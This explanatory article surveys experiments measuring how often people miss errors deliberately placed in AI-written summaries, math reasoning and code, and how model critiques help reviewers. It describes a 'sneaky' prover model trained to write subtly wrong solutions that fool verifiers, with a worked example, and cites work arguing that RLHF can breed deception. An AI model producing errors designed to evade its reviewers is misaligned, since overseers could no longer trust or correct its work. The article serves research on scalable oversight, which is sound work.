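# How Often People Miss Errors Deliberately Placed in AI-Written Text and Code

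## What is measured when a known error is placed in an AI answer

An inserted flaw is an error that someone deliberately puts into a text or program, recording what it is and where it is. Researchers use inserted flaws to measure how well people check the output of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They place an error in a summary, a piece of code, a chain of reasoning or a draft message to a patient, give it to reviewers, and count how often they find the error.

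The count matters to anyone who signs off on a model's draft. It also matters for training, because companies train models partly on people's judgements of their answers, and an error that nobody notices does not affect those judgements.

### How ratings become a reward

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three processes. First, people judge a model's answers, often just by choosing which of two they prefer. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to those judgements, so that it predicts how people would rate answers they haven't seen. Finally, they adjust the original model so that its answers score highly with the reward model.

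A common version of the middle step gives each answer a score r and assumes that

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores mean even odds. A one-point lead for A means that about 73% of people would prefer it, and a two-point lead means about 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded preferences most probable. The fit uses no separate record of which answers were true.

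Suppose two answers give the year in which a bridge opened, and the one with the wrong year is better written than the one with the right year. A rater who does not check the year picks the better-written answer, and the training data then record a preference for the wrong one. If both are equally well written, the rater picks more or less at random, so over many such pairs the model is not penalised for getting the year wrong. Casper and colleagues make the general point that the reward model learns what people approve of, and that training can exploit any gap between that and what is actually good. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses the problem mathematically for raters who see only part of what a model did, and argues that deceptive behaviour can result. How far the reward shifts depends partly on the miss rate.

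OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that as ChatGPT becomes more accurate, its remaining mistakes become subtler and harder for the people comparing answers to spot.

RLHF is now only one part of how developers refine a model after its initial training on raw text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it beside a newer method for tasks with verifiable answers, and describes RLHF's contribution as largely style and preferences that are hard to quantify. But when a rater chooses between two answers for their style, the choice also favors the factual claims in the preferred answer, including any errors, even if nobody asked the rater to judge them.

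### Why someone has to put the error there

A miss rate needs a denominator, the number of errors that were there to find. For ordinary model output nobody has it. A rater who reports three errors in a summary may have found all of them, or three out of ten. A second rater may add a fourth, and may also share the first one's blind spots. (Statisticians can estimate the remainder from how far several reviewers' finds overlap, but that is a separate question.)

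Errors that people have already caught during ordinary work come with a description, but they are an imperfect substitute for inserted errors because they tend to be ones that people find easy to spot. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) noted this bias in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, where they used both kinds of bug.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a model's critiques, which are written comments pointing out problems in an answer, help people review summaries. If reviewers who see these critiques report more problems, they may have found more errors or accepted more bad advice, and the total alone doesn't show which. Saunders and colleagues therefore asked the people who wrote deliberately misleading summaries to write down the intended critique as well, usually one per summary.

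In the basic procedure, someone alters an AI answer so that it is wrong in a specific place and writes a reference description of the error. A reviewer who has not seen the material before examines the altered answer and reports what they find. Someone then compares the report with the description and marks the error as found or missed.

In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, a paid labeller wrote an honest summary of some aspect of a passage and a misleading one with a flaw meant to be hard to detect. Labellers new to the passage wrote as many critiques as they could think of, and the labeller who wrote the misleading summary checked whether any of them covered the intended flaw. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI had contractors edit Python code that ChatGPT had written and explain each new bug as if they had caught it in code review. Other contractors reviewed the code. Raters then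 saw the explanation next to each critique, without knowing who or what had written the critique, and scored whether it pointed out that bug, from 1 (definitely missed) through 4 (unsure) to 7 (definitely included). No contractor scored their own critique in the evaluation. A scale like this avoids much of the argument over whether a critique found the bug, but calculating a plain miss rate still requires a cutoff score, and that choice determines whether a critique that hints at the bug without stating it counts as a miss.

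With code, a test can partly replace a description of the error. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) ran model-written solutions to programming exercises against hidden tests. When a solution passed, they asked the model for five faulty variants and gave the student the first one that compiled and failed the tests. If none did, the student got the original solution. Failing a test proves that a program is wrong, but it doesn't show whether a reader understood why.

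### Misses, catches and false alarms

The catch rate is the share of flawed items in which the reviewer found the known flaw. The miss rate is one minus the catch rate. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items in which the reviewer reported a flaw. In the invented counts below, three reviewers each read 50 summaries with an inserted flaw and 100 sound ones.

| Reviewer | Flaw found, of 50 flawed | Flaw reported, of 100 sound | Miss rate | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
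|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 35 | 15 | 30% | 70% | 15% |
| Ben | 45 | 39 | 10% | 90% | 39% |
| Cleo | 50 | 100 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

A reviewer who objects to everything will miss no errors, but her reviews are worthless because she objects just as often when nothing is wrong. Asking reviewers to name the flaw makes this strategy harder, but a reviewer can still list every conceivable complaint and include the right one. McAleese and colleagues therefore had raters record whether each critique contained a nitpick or a made-up problem, as well as whether it caught the bug.

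Ben and Ana are the more interesting pair. Signal detection theory, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply to people overseeing AI, separates how well a reviewer can tell flawed from sound (sensitivity, written d′) from how much evidence the reviewer wants before objecting (the criterion, c). In the usual formulas,

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

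c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

where z turns a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Ana's d′ is 0.52 + 1.04 = 1.56. Ben's is 1.28 + 0.28, which is also 1.56. He is no better than Ana at telling the summaries apart. He objects on thinner evidence: his c is about −0.50 and hers about 0.26, and a lower value means a greater readiness to reject. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the same two quantities to language models that oversee AI advice, where a change that makes the overseer warier could easily pass for one that makes it sharper.

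A miss rate means little without a false alarm rate, and not all studies report one. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers to test AI reviewers but did not measure false positives. Measuring them takes work because an answer nobody has tampered with can still contain a natural error, one its author was not asked to make. A complaint about a "sound" item may therefore be correct, and someone has to judge each complaint. Saunders and colleagues gave this job to the people who wrote their misleading summaries.

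The term "false positive" is used for two opposite mistakes. Litvak uses it for a reported error that does not exist. Elsewhere it means a wrong answer that a reviewer judged correct, which is a false approval and counts as a miss. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) calls a false approval a "false success".

### Four things that count as a catch

Studies also differ on what a reviewer has to do to get credit for catching an error. For example, a council report states that a bridge will close to lorries for six weeks. A model summarises it correctly, and someone then changes "lorries" to "all traffic" in the summary. An editor who has skimmed the report then reviews the altered summary.

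When asked to name any flaws, she writes that the part about the closure "sounds a bit strong". The reference description reads "only lorries are affected". Most checkers would mark her answer as a miss because she has not said what is wrong.

Suppose a reviewer rates a summary containing a planted error 4 out of 7, when she would have given the unaltered summary a 6. The error lowered her rating, but the rating alone doesn't show why, because it also reflects everything else about the text. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) argues that a single preference score is likely to obscure factual errors for this reason. A reviewer can also notice an error but leave the rating unchanged because she thinks the error is minor.

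If the reviewer sees the altered and unaltered summaries side by side, she can spot the one phrase that differs, check it against the report and choose the correct version, which counts as a catch. Few comparisons in RLHF are this easy, because two answers to a question usually differ throughout, and a rater has to weigh an error against length, tone and layout. *Style Over Substance* (2023) tests this by having crowd workers and experts compare answers that deliberately vary in both length and factual errors. Scores from paired choices also need a correction for guessing. If a reviewer sees the flaw with probability p and otherwise guesses at random, the share of correct choices is p + (1 − p)/2, so a score of 70% means that the reviewer saw the flaw only 40% of the time.

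Finally, she could be asked to get the summary ready to send, with ten more waiting. If she fixes a comma and sends it with "all traffic" still in place, she has missed the error. This measure is the closest to office and clinical practice. The review article *For the record* describes how a model drafts medical notes and a clinician edits and approves them. The measure can also overstate how many errors a reviewer notices. If she rewrote the paragraph from the report because she disliked its style, she would remove the error without noticing it.

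That is two catches and two misses for one person and one flaw. A yes-or-no verdict also does not always match whether the reviewer named the flaw. Shen and colleagues, whose reviewers are models, checked whether rejections of wrong code named the defect that a failing test had exposed or complained about something else, and whether reviews that accepted wrong code had mentioned the defect anyway. Describing a defect and then accepting the code is a different failure from never seeing the defect, but a count of false approvals combines the two. The students in the study by Pădurean and colleagues could see which test their program had failed, so their repairs measure whether they could fix a fault they knew existed, but give little evidence of whether they would have suspected one.

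### Design choices that move the number

Even with the outcome fixed, the experimenter has a lot of influence over the miss rate.

Who inserts the error affects what is measured. A person paid to hide an error will think of different errors from those a model makes by accident, and a model asked to insert one may produce something that is not really wrong. For *FLAWS* (2025), a set of scientific papers with errors inserted by models, the researchers had people check whether a sample of the insertions were valid errors. The inserter also decides what kind of error it is. If a sentence has been deleted, nothing on the page looks wrong, and the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

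Some studies then select for errors that are hard to find. McAleese and colleagues gave the contractors who inserted bugs a critic model (a language model that writes critiques) and asked them to confirm that it missed each bug in at least one of three tries, but did not strictly enforce this. Such selection can change the miss rate substantially even if the reviewers stay the same. If people miss 10% of easy flaws and 70% of hard ones, the miss rate is 40% for an even mixture and 70% if the easy flaws are removed.

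Time limits vary just as much. Saunders and colleagues set none and told labellers to take long enough to cover all possible critiques at least 90% of the time. McAleese and colleagues' code reviewers took a median of around fifty minutes per example. In a separate test, contractors from the same pool had up to twenty minutes to pick the working program out of a pair.

That test also barred them from running the code. The fifty-minute reviewers could run it and consult reference manuals. Access to tools or sources can determine whether a reviewer is able to confirm an error. Without the council report, the editor could at most have suspected that "all traffic" was wrong. Some studies also show reviewers a model's critiques, highlights or links to sources. Miss rates from this kind of assisted review should be reported separately from those of people working unaided.

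Reviewers in these experiments also differ in what they know about the likelihood of errors. Pădurean and colleagues told students that the model was likely to make mistakes. The labellers in the summary experiment were asked to list criticisms, which strongly hinted that the text had flaws. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an experiment on an AI reviewer of financial statements, gives the reviewer an error rate and the time lost to each missed error. Looking up a line takes three minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours, so checking everything, which takes 27 minutes, saves time on average once more than 4.5% of drafts are wrong. Most people who read a model's answer get neither an error rate nor a warning, and how they behave when flaws are rare is a separate question.

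## Experiments with misleading summaries and flawed reasoning

The experiment by Saunders and colleagues, which OpenAI published in June 2022, appears to be the first sizeable measurement of how often people miss a flaw deliberately put into a summary. Each summary used at most a paragraph to cover one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting or a politician's reasons for a policy. The texts were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages (mostly news). For this experiment the researchers chose longer passages, of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens (very roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words), to see a larger effect from their critic model. Long passages probably also cause people working unaided to miss more flaws, because they have more text to search.

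### Summaries written to mislead

Each question had an honest summary and a misleading one, both written by the same labeller, and an answer from the researchers' best model. Reviewers checked each of the three either unaided or with the model's critiques. This made six conditions, and six labellers took one each.

The labellers wrote the misleading summaries from scratch instead of altering a model's, so the flaws may differ from those models produce. The researchers asked for summaries that were clearly wrong but would take a reader a long time to recognise as wrong. Labellers could contradict something the passage only implied, or leave out an important detail that was easy to overlook, and they were supposed to make the flaw severe. An ordinary answer elsewhere in the paper illustrates such an omission. It describes the setting of a story about a quiet king as a medieval kingdom, but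 leaves out that the kingdom is in the video game Minecraft.

Labellers were told to be exhaustive, but also to read only as much of the passage as they needed. Someone who stopped halfway because the summary seemed fine could not have noticed that it left out a fact from the second half.

In the assisted conditions, labellers saw up to eight critiques from the model, sorted by its estimate of how helpful each was. They could click a critique to copy it into their own list and edit it there. Assisted labellers could therefore catch the flaw by recognising a correct critique, which is easier than coming up with one. OpenAI later extended model-written critiques to code with a critic model called CriticGPT.

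Unaided labellers found the intended flaw 27 ± 5% of the time, and assisted labellers found it 45 ± 5% of the time. The miss rates are therefore 73% and 55%.

The ± figures are one standard error, so a 95% interval is about twice as wide: the unaided miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between 63% and 83%. If the two groups are independent, the standard error of the 18-point difference is

√(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1 points

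and the 95% interval runs from about 4 to 32 points. The critiques very probably helped, but the experiment leaves open whether they helped a little or a lot. Labellers in both groups read the same summaries, and a flaw that is hard for one person is likely to be hard for another, so an analysis that paired the results by summary might narrow the interval somewhat.

The paper's list of contributions gives the gain as finding the intended critiques "50% more often", but its own figures give a ratio of 45/27, or about two thirds more. Given the margins of error, the ratio could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 2.5, so neither figure is precise.

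### Whether the extra critiques were valid

Assisted labellers could have found more of the intended flaws just by accepting every suggestion, so the people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether each critique was valid. They considered 73% of the critiques from unaided labellers valid and 71% of those from assisted labellers, so the assisted labellers were evidently not accepting suggestions indiscriminately.

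But people also made more invalid critiques with assistance, because the total number of critiques grew by more than half while the share that were valid stayed level. Valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary. Dividing by the shares above gives a total of about 0.85 critiques per summary unaided and 1.35 assisted, so invalid critiques rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. The check also can't be used to estimate a false alarm rate, because every summary in it had a flaw.

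Summaries that people wrote to contain one deliberate flaw also had unintended errors. Unaided reviewers wrote about 0.18 valid critiques of these errors per summary, and assisted reviewers wrote about 0.24.

On ordinary model answers, unaided labellers found something to criticise in 54% of cases, and labellers assisted by critiques did so in 78%. Without a reference description, it is impossible to tell how much of the increase consists of real flaws that people had overlooked. Across the three kinds of answer, most of the additional critiques were about minor problems, and most concerned missing content. Assisted labellers also found more major and critical problems, and somewhat more inaccuracies. The critiques also lowered the average rating of ordinary answers from 5.6 to 4.9, on a scale where 7 meant a perfect answer. This matters because ratings of this kind are used to train reward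 models.

OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), a summary of the work for a general audience, lists the ease of the task as a limitation, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the 73% miss rate. People understand this kind of summarising well, and evaluating one summary takes them only about ten minutes. The critic model had also learned from critiques by the same pool of labellers. Saunders and colleagues describe the arrangement as using the model to make the labellers more careful. On that reading, the labellers could have found many of the missed flaws themselves if they had taken more care.

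In an earlier trial, labellers spent about 6.3 minutes on an answer whether they saw no critiques or eight. They produced an average of 0.74 critiques of their own when shown none, 1.06 when shown four, and 1.31 when shown eight.

A less well-known experiment in the paper's appendix matters more for training. The researchers first tried giving critiques to people who were comparing answers, as raters usually do in RLHF, and measured their accuracy against the judgement of five unassisted people. Human-written critiques produced a statistically significant improvement, but the improvement from model-written critiques was small and within the noise. The team dropped this set-up because it needed much more labelling to show any effect. The 18-point gain therefore came from people who were asked to list flaws, and this work doesn't show that a model's critiques help people choose the better of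 two answers.

### Links from a summary to its source

Critiques tell the reader what might be wrong, but a tool can also leave that judgement to the reader and just make checking faster. Saunders and colleagues tried a version of this in which clicking on a critique highlighted supporting quotations in the summary or the passage. It saved labellers a little under a minute and had no effect on how many critiques they found. Highlighting the longest run of words shared by the critique and the text saved almost as much time.

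Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024), in *Traceable Text*, linked the summary itself to the source and found a far larger effect. In their system, GPT-4 summarises a doctor's note for the patient, splits the summary into small claims and matches each claim to a passage in the note. Hovering over a claim highlights the matching passage. A claim with no basis in the note either has no link or links to a passage that contradicts it. In one example, the summary mentions tests to monitor a patient's blood pressure, but in the linked passage the doctor calls her hypertension stable and requests no tests for it.

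This study used errors that GPT-4 had made on its own. The researchers chose summaries in which it had hallucinated, either contradicting the note or adding something that did not follow from it. Such summaries were a minority. Doctors who reviewed 34 of GPT-4's summaries reported fabrications in three and unsupported extrapolations in three. The experiment still belongs with the others here because the researchers knew what each error was and wrote a question about it.

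They recruited 21 people, 16 of them through a university's patient and family advisory council, and excluded one person who didn't finish from the analysis. Each of the others answered four questions about summaries with hallucinations, two with links and two without. To answer correctly, a reader had to notice that the summary and the note disagreed and work out which answer the note supported. Without links, 12.5% of answers were correct (5 of 40), and with links, 70% were (28 of 40). The average time per question also fell with links, from 2.9 minutes to 1.8.

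The first figure, 12.5%, is the share of questions answered correctly. The other 87.5% is not a miss rate, because readers can get a question wrong for other reasons. Each question had five options, and readers had to tick all the correct ones and no others, so a guesser would succeed about 3% of the time. In a second round, the participants answered similar questions about summaries that doctors had checked and corrected. Even though these summaries contained no errors, participants got only 75% right without links. They got 90% right with links, but the difference was not statistically significant. The hallucinations presumably account for most of the gap between 12.5% and 75%, although the two rounds used different questions.

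Participants were told only in the second round that experts had validated the summaries, so this false assurance can't explain why they did so badly in the first. Length can't explain it either, because a typical note had about 300 words, a typical summary had 150, and the two appeared side by side on the screen. Clinical shorthand is a more likely reason. A lay reader who doesn't know that "SEM" in a cardiac examination refers to a heart murmur may be unable to use that evidence to check the summary.

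Participants' confidence did not follow their accuracy. Readers without links were wrong seven times out of eight, but they reported about as much confidence in their answers as readers with links and found the questions about equally difficult.

The large effect partly makes up for the small size of the study, but the effect depends on the links being correct. Doctors checked 159 links and found 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 wrong. A wrong link can make a false claim look well supported, and highlighting can lead readers to trust the text more than they should.

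### One flaw and three miss rates

A more recent experiment inserted flaws into recommendations, which are similar enough to summaries to be relevant here, and measured several outcomes for the same errors. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday tasks such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation. A brief listing the plan's requirements stayed on screen next to the chatbot's answer, which was about 200 words long. Each participant saw three answers, two of which each broke one requirement. For example, if the brief called for installation within a week, the answer might propose a plan that took two weeks. The researchers prepared the paragraphs in advance with a language model, and two of the researchers checked that each faulty paragraph broke exactly one requirement.

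Half the participants answered two questions from the chatbot about their preferences before getting the recommendation, and the other half got it straight away. The first column of figures in the table is for the participants who got no questions.

| What counts as a catch | Missed, no questions first | Missed, questions first |
|---|---|---|
| The person named the broken requirement when asking for changes | 62% | 70% |
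| The person said afterwards that they had noticed it | 50% | 60% |
| The person asked for any change at all | 39% | 52% |

The third row makes the reviewers look best but is the least informative. People who had seen no questions also asked for changes to 39% of the answers that satisfied every requirement, often because they would have preferred something else, and they must have sent back some of the flawed answers for the same reason. The second row relies on what participants said they had noticed only after the researchers had explained the flaw to them, and it's easy to believe in hindsight that one saw something. When people said they had noticed the flaw, they had named it in their request 72% of the time and had let the faulty paragraph stand 24% of the time. Of the three measures, naming the flaw is the closest to what Saunders and colleagues counted.

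People who had answered the chatbot's questions spent an average of 55 seconds reading the recommendation before they evaluated it, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted more of the flawed answers, a statistically significant difference. They also noticed and named fewer of the flaws, but those differences could have been due to chance. They named 23% of the flaws in parts of the plan that a question had touched on and 37% of those elsewhere. The questions gave them no information about whether the answer was correct, but they may have trusted it because the chatbot seemed to have understood them.

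All of these rates are for flaws that the researchers chose because people could find them. In a pilot with 21 participants, Zheng and colleagues also tested factual errors, which contradicted a source that the reader could open. Six people identified the broken requirement, but only one identified the factual error, a miss rate of 95%. The sample is tiny, but this is the sort of error people most often have in mind when they worry about hallucinations. The researchers left factual errors out of the main experiment because they could hardly have compared two groups if almost nobody in either found anything. The OpenAI team that tested code reviewers did the opposite and looked for bugs that its critic model had trouble finding.

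### Solutions that a model writes to deceive

A worked solution to a mathematics problem should be easier to check than a summary, because the problem and the steps contain everything the reader needs, and a single wrong step is enough to reject the argument. Experiments that test whether people find errors planted in such reasoning seem to be rarer than those on text and code.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model to write wrong solutions that looked right, though their main aim was to make correct solutions easier to check. A large model, the prover, solved school mathematics problems, and a much smaller one, the verifier, estimated whether each solution was correct. In every round, the researchers first trained the verifier on correct and incorrect solutions from earlier provers, then used reinforcement learning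 to train the prover in two roles. In the "helpful" role, the prover was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role, for wrong solutions that convinced it. The researchers told the sneaky prover to include a subtle flaw that changed the answer, and warned it of negative feedback if the flaw was too obvious.

Early sneaky solutions were often full of obvious mistakes, while later ones tended to have a single flaw in otherwise sound work. In one later solution, Tom and Jerry want to paint rooms with a total area of 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint covers 400. The solution adds up the rooms correctly but gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25. The remaining steps follow from that number, rounding up to four gallons at $50 each and having each man pay $100. The correct quotient is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each man owes $75. Not all late solutions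 were this subtle. Another counts the days from November 1 to February 28 by subtracting 11 from 28.

Ten contractors judged sneaky solutions, with up to a minute for each, and labelled a smaller share correctly in later rounds than at first. This is weak evidence that flaws that fool a small model also fool people in a hurry, because the contractors saw the rounds in order over about a month. Fatigue could have caused the decline, or practice could have hidden a steeper one, and Kirchner and colleagues describe this part of the study as potentially flawed. The contractors also only marked each solution correct or incorrect, so a rejection doesn't show that they had found the flaw.

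The main human test in the paper was much larger, with 75 contractors, nearly 16,000 judgements and a 45-second limit. It left out the sneaky solutions, and its wrong solutions came from models meant to give correct answers. After the researchers trained a model only to reach correct answers, its solutions grew long and strange, and contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately than its earlier solutions.

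### Errors in a single step

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, come closest to directly measuring how often people miss errors in reasoning. They used the same kind of school mathematics problem and an existing dataset of solutions in which someone had introduced an error and marked the faulty step. The errors were of nine types, including wrong arithmetic, a missing step, a faulty unit conversion and an invented fact. Each participant reviewed ten solutions without a time limit, one for each type of error and one that was correct. Participants also had to identify the wrong step in any solution they judged incorrect.

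The 125 participants whose results counted were undergraduates who had all taken at least one mathematics course beyond high school. Those who read the solutions as plain text gave the right verdict 73.5% of the time and identified the step containing the error 66.1% of the time.

The verdict figure counts correct judgments of the one sound solution as well as catches of the nine flawed ones. If every student judged the sound solution correctly, they caught about 71% of the flawed ones, and if none did, they caught about 82%, so the miss rate by verdict is roughly between 18% and 29%. Because nine of the ten solutions were flawed, a student who marked everything as incorrect would have scored 90%, well above the average. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and explain that a balanced set would have needed 18 problems, which they thought would tire people out.

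Whether students found the wrong step is the better measure, because a student could reject every solution without finding any errors. If the 66.1% is a share of all the flawed solutions, students reading plain text missed about a third of the errors in grade-school arithmetic. They had no time limit and took about 65 seconds per problem.

Other students saw the same solutions in one of three interactive formats. A diagram that showed each quantity as a node, with arrows for the operations, raised the share of correctly identified steps to 85.2%. A pseudocode version reached 80.1%, and text that readers could go through one step at a time reached 79.3%. All three did better than plain text, and the differences among them were not statistically significant. The diagram may therefore matter less than features the formats shared, such as a short list of the quantities in the problem and a consistent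 colour for each one. The paper reports the same overall test statistic for verdicts, identified steps and response times. It is very unlikely to be correct for all three, which is a reason to treat the significance levels with some caution.

The students' miss rate of a third is less than half of what Saunders and colleagues found for misleading summaries. The students had a few short steps to check, almost every solution was wrong, and nobody had tried to hide the errors. The labellers had to search a passage of perhaps 2,000 words for a flaw that a colleague had designed to escape their notice. These differences in conditions probably explain more of the gap than whether people were checking reasoning or summaries.

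*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) examined how missing a flawed step affects people's opinion of an answer. Participants read flawed and clean chains of reasoning and rated their agreement and trust on scales from 1 to 7. Those who missed the error rated the flawed chain about as highly as a clean one, while those who flagged it gave markedly lower ratings. Participants who agreed with the model's conclusion were also less likely to examine the reasoning behind it, but it is hard to tell which caused which, because finding an error is a reason to stop agreeing.

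## Experiments with bugs inserted into model-written code

Reviewers can run a program, unlike a summary, but many bugs survive this test because the program fails only on inputs they didn't try. In one task, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens a file only if it is inside a folder called "/safedir". Its program checked whether the file's full path began with "/safedir", so it would also open files in a folder called "/safedir_old". A reviewer who tried one file inside "/safedir" and one in an unrelated folder would see the right behaviour both times.

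ChatGPT made that error by itself, and CriticGPT, OpenAI's critic model for code, pointed it out. McAleese and colleagues use the example to show what the critic does. Their experiment, published in June 2024, appears to be the most direct test of how often paid reviewers miss bugs deliberately inserted into a model's code.

### How contractors made the bugs hard to find

The programs came from OpenAI's RLHF data. The researchers selected ChatGPT answers in which at least half the lines were Python and kept only the largest block of code from each. Most of the programs were short, probably a few dozen lines.

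The contractors who inserted bugs into these programs were supposed to confirm that a critic model missed each one in at least one of three tries. This is a weaker filter than it sounds. If the critic finds a certain bug with probability q on each try, and the tries are independent, the probability that it misses the bug at least once is

1 − q³

The filter mainly removes bugs that the critic finds almost every time. A bug that the critic finds half the time passes the filter 88% of the time, and one that it finds 90% of the time still passes 27% of the time.

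The check can still raise the miss rate a good deal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half the bugs contractors think of are easy and half are hard. The critic finds easy bugs 95% of the time, and people miss 20% of them. The critic finds hard bugs 40% of the time, and people miss 70% of them. Without the check, people miss 45% of the bugs. With it, 14% of the easy bugs and 94% of the hard ones pass the check, so easy bugs make up only about 13% of the final set, and people miss about 63% of that set.

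The example assumes that people and the critic find the same bugs hard to catch. If they don't, the check lowers the critic's catch rate but leaves people's roughly where it was. McAleese and colleagues report that the check made the bugs noticeably subtler, and that even the research team found them harder to spot. They also gave contractors an updated critic twice during the project, so contractors tried to get some bugs past ChatGPT and others past an early CriticGPT. The results therefore describe hard bugs and can't be used to estimate how many errors people miss in an average ChatGPT program.

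Inserting a bug can leave traces, such as an odd variable name or a change of style, that could reveal it to someone who didn't understand the code. To check for this, the researchers trained models to tell altered programs from unaltered ones. Small models had difficulty and larger ones did better, which suggests that no simple trace revealed the changes.

### The reviewers and the scoring

The reviewers came from the pool of contractors whose judgements OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, so the kind of errors they miss can affect a real reward model. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could decline tasks but declined only 4% of them, typically because the task wasn't in English or was broken. They worked under generous conditions, with about fifty minutes per program and the freedom to run the code.

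Raters scored four critiques of the same program side by side, each from 1 to 7, because people use a scale more consistently within one comparison than across tasks.

Raters agreed more on whether a critique pointed out the known bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. Raters have a reference description of the bug, so they only have to decide whether the critique describes the same problem. To judge whether a critique is comprehensive, they have to know about any serious problems it left out, which reviewers struggle to find.

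Overall quality is even harder to agree on because it involves trade-offs. One critique might describe a serious bug correctly but also make a false claim, while another makes two minor points that are both true. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when the program was a low-rated ChatGPT answer with no reference description. They agreed significantly more when the program had an inserted bug with a description.

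### People found fewer bugs than the models

CriticGPT caught the most inserted bugs, followed by an ordinary version of ChatGPT prompted to write critiques. The contractors caught far fewer than either. The paper shows the three catch rates only in a chart, so the ranking is more certain than any exact miss rate. On programs with inserted bugs, raters preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time.

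CriticGPT had an advantage over the contractors because it had trained on bugs inserted in the same way. It had learned to ignore many types of error that were rare among those bugs. ChatGPT had no such training, and contractors had designed many of the bugs to get past it. It still caught many more bugs than people did, so comparing people with ChatGPT is more informative than comparing them with CriticGPT.

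McAleese and colleagues read the human critiques and give three reasons for the shortfall. The most important is that contractors who worked without a model's help made fewer comments. Next, many tasks required knowledge that the contractors sometimes lacked, such as familiarity with a particular Python library. Finally, some of the bugs were very hard to spot. The researchers ranked these reasons by judgement and did not run an experiment that varied the length of reviews or the reviewers' expertise.

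If people missed the inserted bugs mainly because their reviews were short, the miss rate partly measures how much they chose to write. A reviewer who reported one of ChatGPT's own errors and then stopped would be counted as missing the inserted bug, even if she would have found it in another ten minutes.

Some of the gap between people and models may come from how readily they report a bug (criterion, in signal detection theory) rather than how well they distinguish bugs from correct code (sensitivity). On another set of programs, people's critiques contained far fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than the models' did, and McAleese and colleagues found that models that invent more bugs also tend to catch more real ones. But criterion can't explain all the differences in detection, because CriticGPT caught more inserted bugs than ChatGPT did and also reported fewer invented ones.

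The researchers think some people could surely beat these models. Their contractors represent the people whose ratings trained ChatGPT, so the result is weak evidence about the best programmers. The models in the comparison are also old. OpenAI later wrote, in an account of the code reviewer it built for its Codex coding agent, that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and was unsuitable for practical deployment. The newer reviewer can search a whole repository and run code, so the gap between models and unaided people has probably grown.

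### What CriticGPT did for reviewers

Some contractors received a form already filled in with CriticGPT's critique. They could keep, reword or delete its comments and add their own. They often left comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often reworded them or added new ones.

The main results for these assisted reviewers concern a different set of bugs, which ChatGPT had made itself and a contractor had caught during ordinary rating work. These bugs are easier to find and less severe on average than the inserted ones. On these programs, assisted reviewers wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than unaided reviewers did, meaning that raters saw fewer clear and severe problems missing from the critiques. The assisted critiques were no more comprehensive than those CriticGPT wrote alone, but the reviewers removed some of CriticGPT's nitpicks and invented bugs.

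Raters preferred the assisted critiques to the unaided ones 60.4% of the time. The paper gives a range of 58.0% to 62.8%, but this is a 69% interval, about one standard error on either side. A 95% interval would run from roughly 56% to 65%. Raters preferred critiques by CriticGPT alone to those by unaided people 62.8% of the time, so there is no evidence here that they liked assisted critiques more than CriticGPT's own.

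In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that people who use CriticGPT to review code "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This figure is the share of comparisons in which another contractor preferred the assisted critique, not the share of bugs caught. It would have been 50% if the help had made no difference. Contractors may have preferred the assisted critiques because they identified more bugs, but also because they were clearer or more detailed.

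McAleese and colleagues published no catch rate for assisted reviewers on inserted bugs, so their results can't be compared with the rise from 27% to 45% that Saunders and colleagues measured for summaries. The abstract of the McAleese paper states that people working with critics catch "similar numbers of bugs" to critics alone. If that also holds for inserted bugs, assisted reviewers must have caught many more of them than unaided reviewers did. It is also uncertain how far better critiques lead to better choices between answers, since critiques did not significantly help contractors pick the working program from a pair of solutions to competition problems.

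### Critics trained without inserted bugs

OpenAI used the inserted bugs for both training and testing. After altering a program, a contractor ranked four critiques of it, three written by models and one made from the contractor's own descriptions of the bugs. The researchers then used the overall ratings to train the critic model with RLHF. Companies train chatbots the same way, but these raters knew where at least one of the errors was.

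The team also trained some critics using only comparisons of critiques of unaltered programs. These critics did much worse at finding both the inserted bugs and the natural errors that contractors had previously caught. GPT-4 scored this test, imitating the human evaluation, and the researchers did not report human ratings for these critics.

They suspect that disagreement between raters was the cause. Without a reference description, raters agree less about which critique is better, and a reward model trained on inconsistent judgements predicts quality less well. A rater who doesn't know about a serious bug may well prefer a confident critique of something harmless, and the critic is then rewarded for missing the bug.

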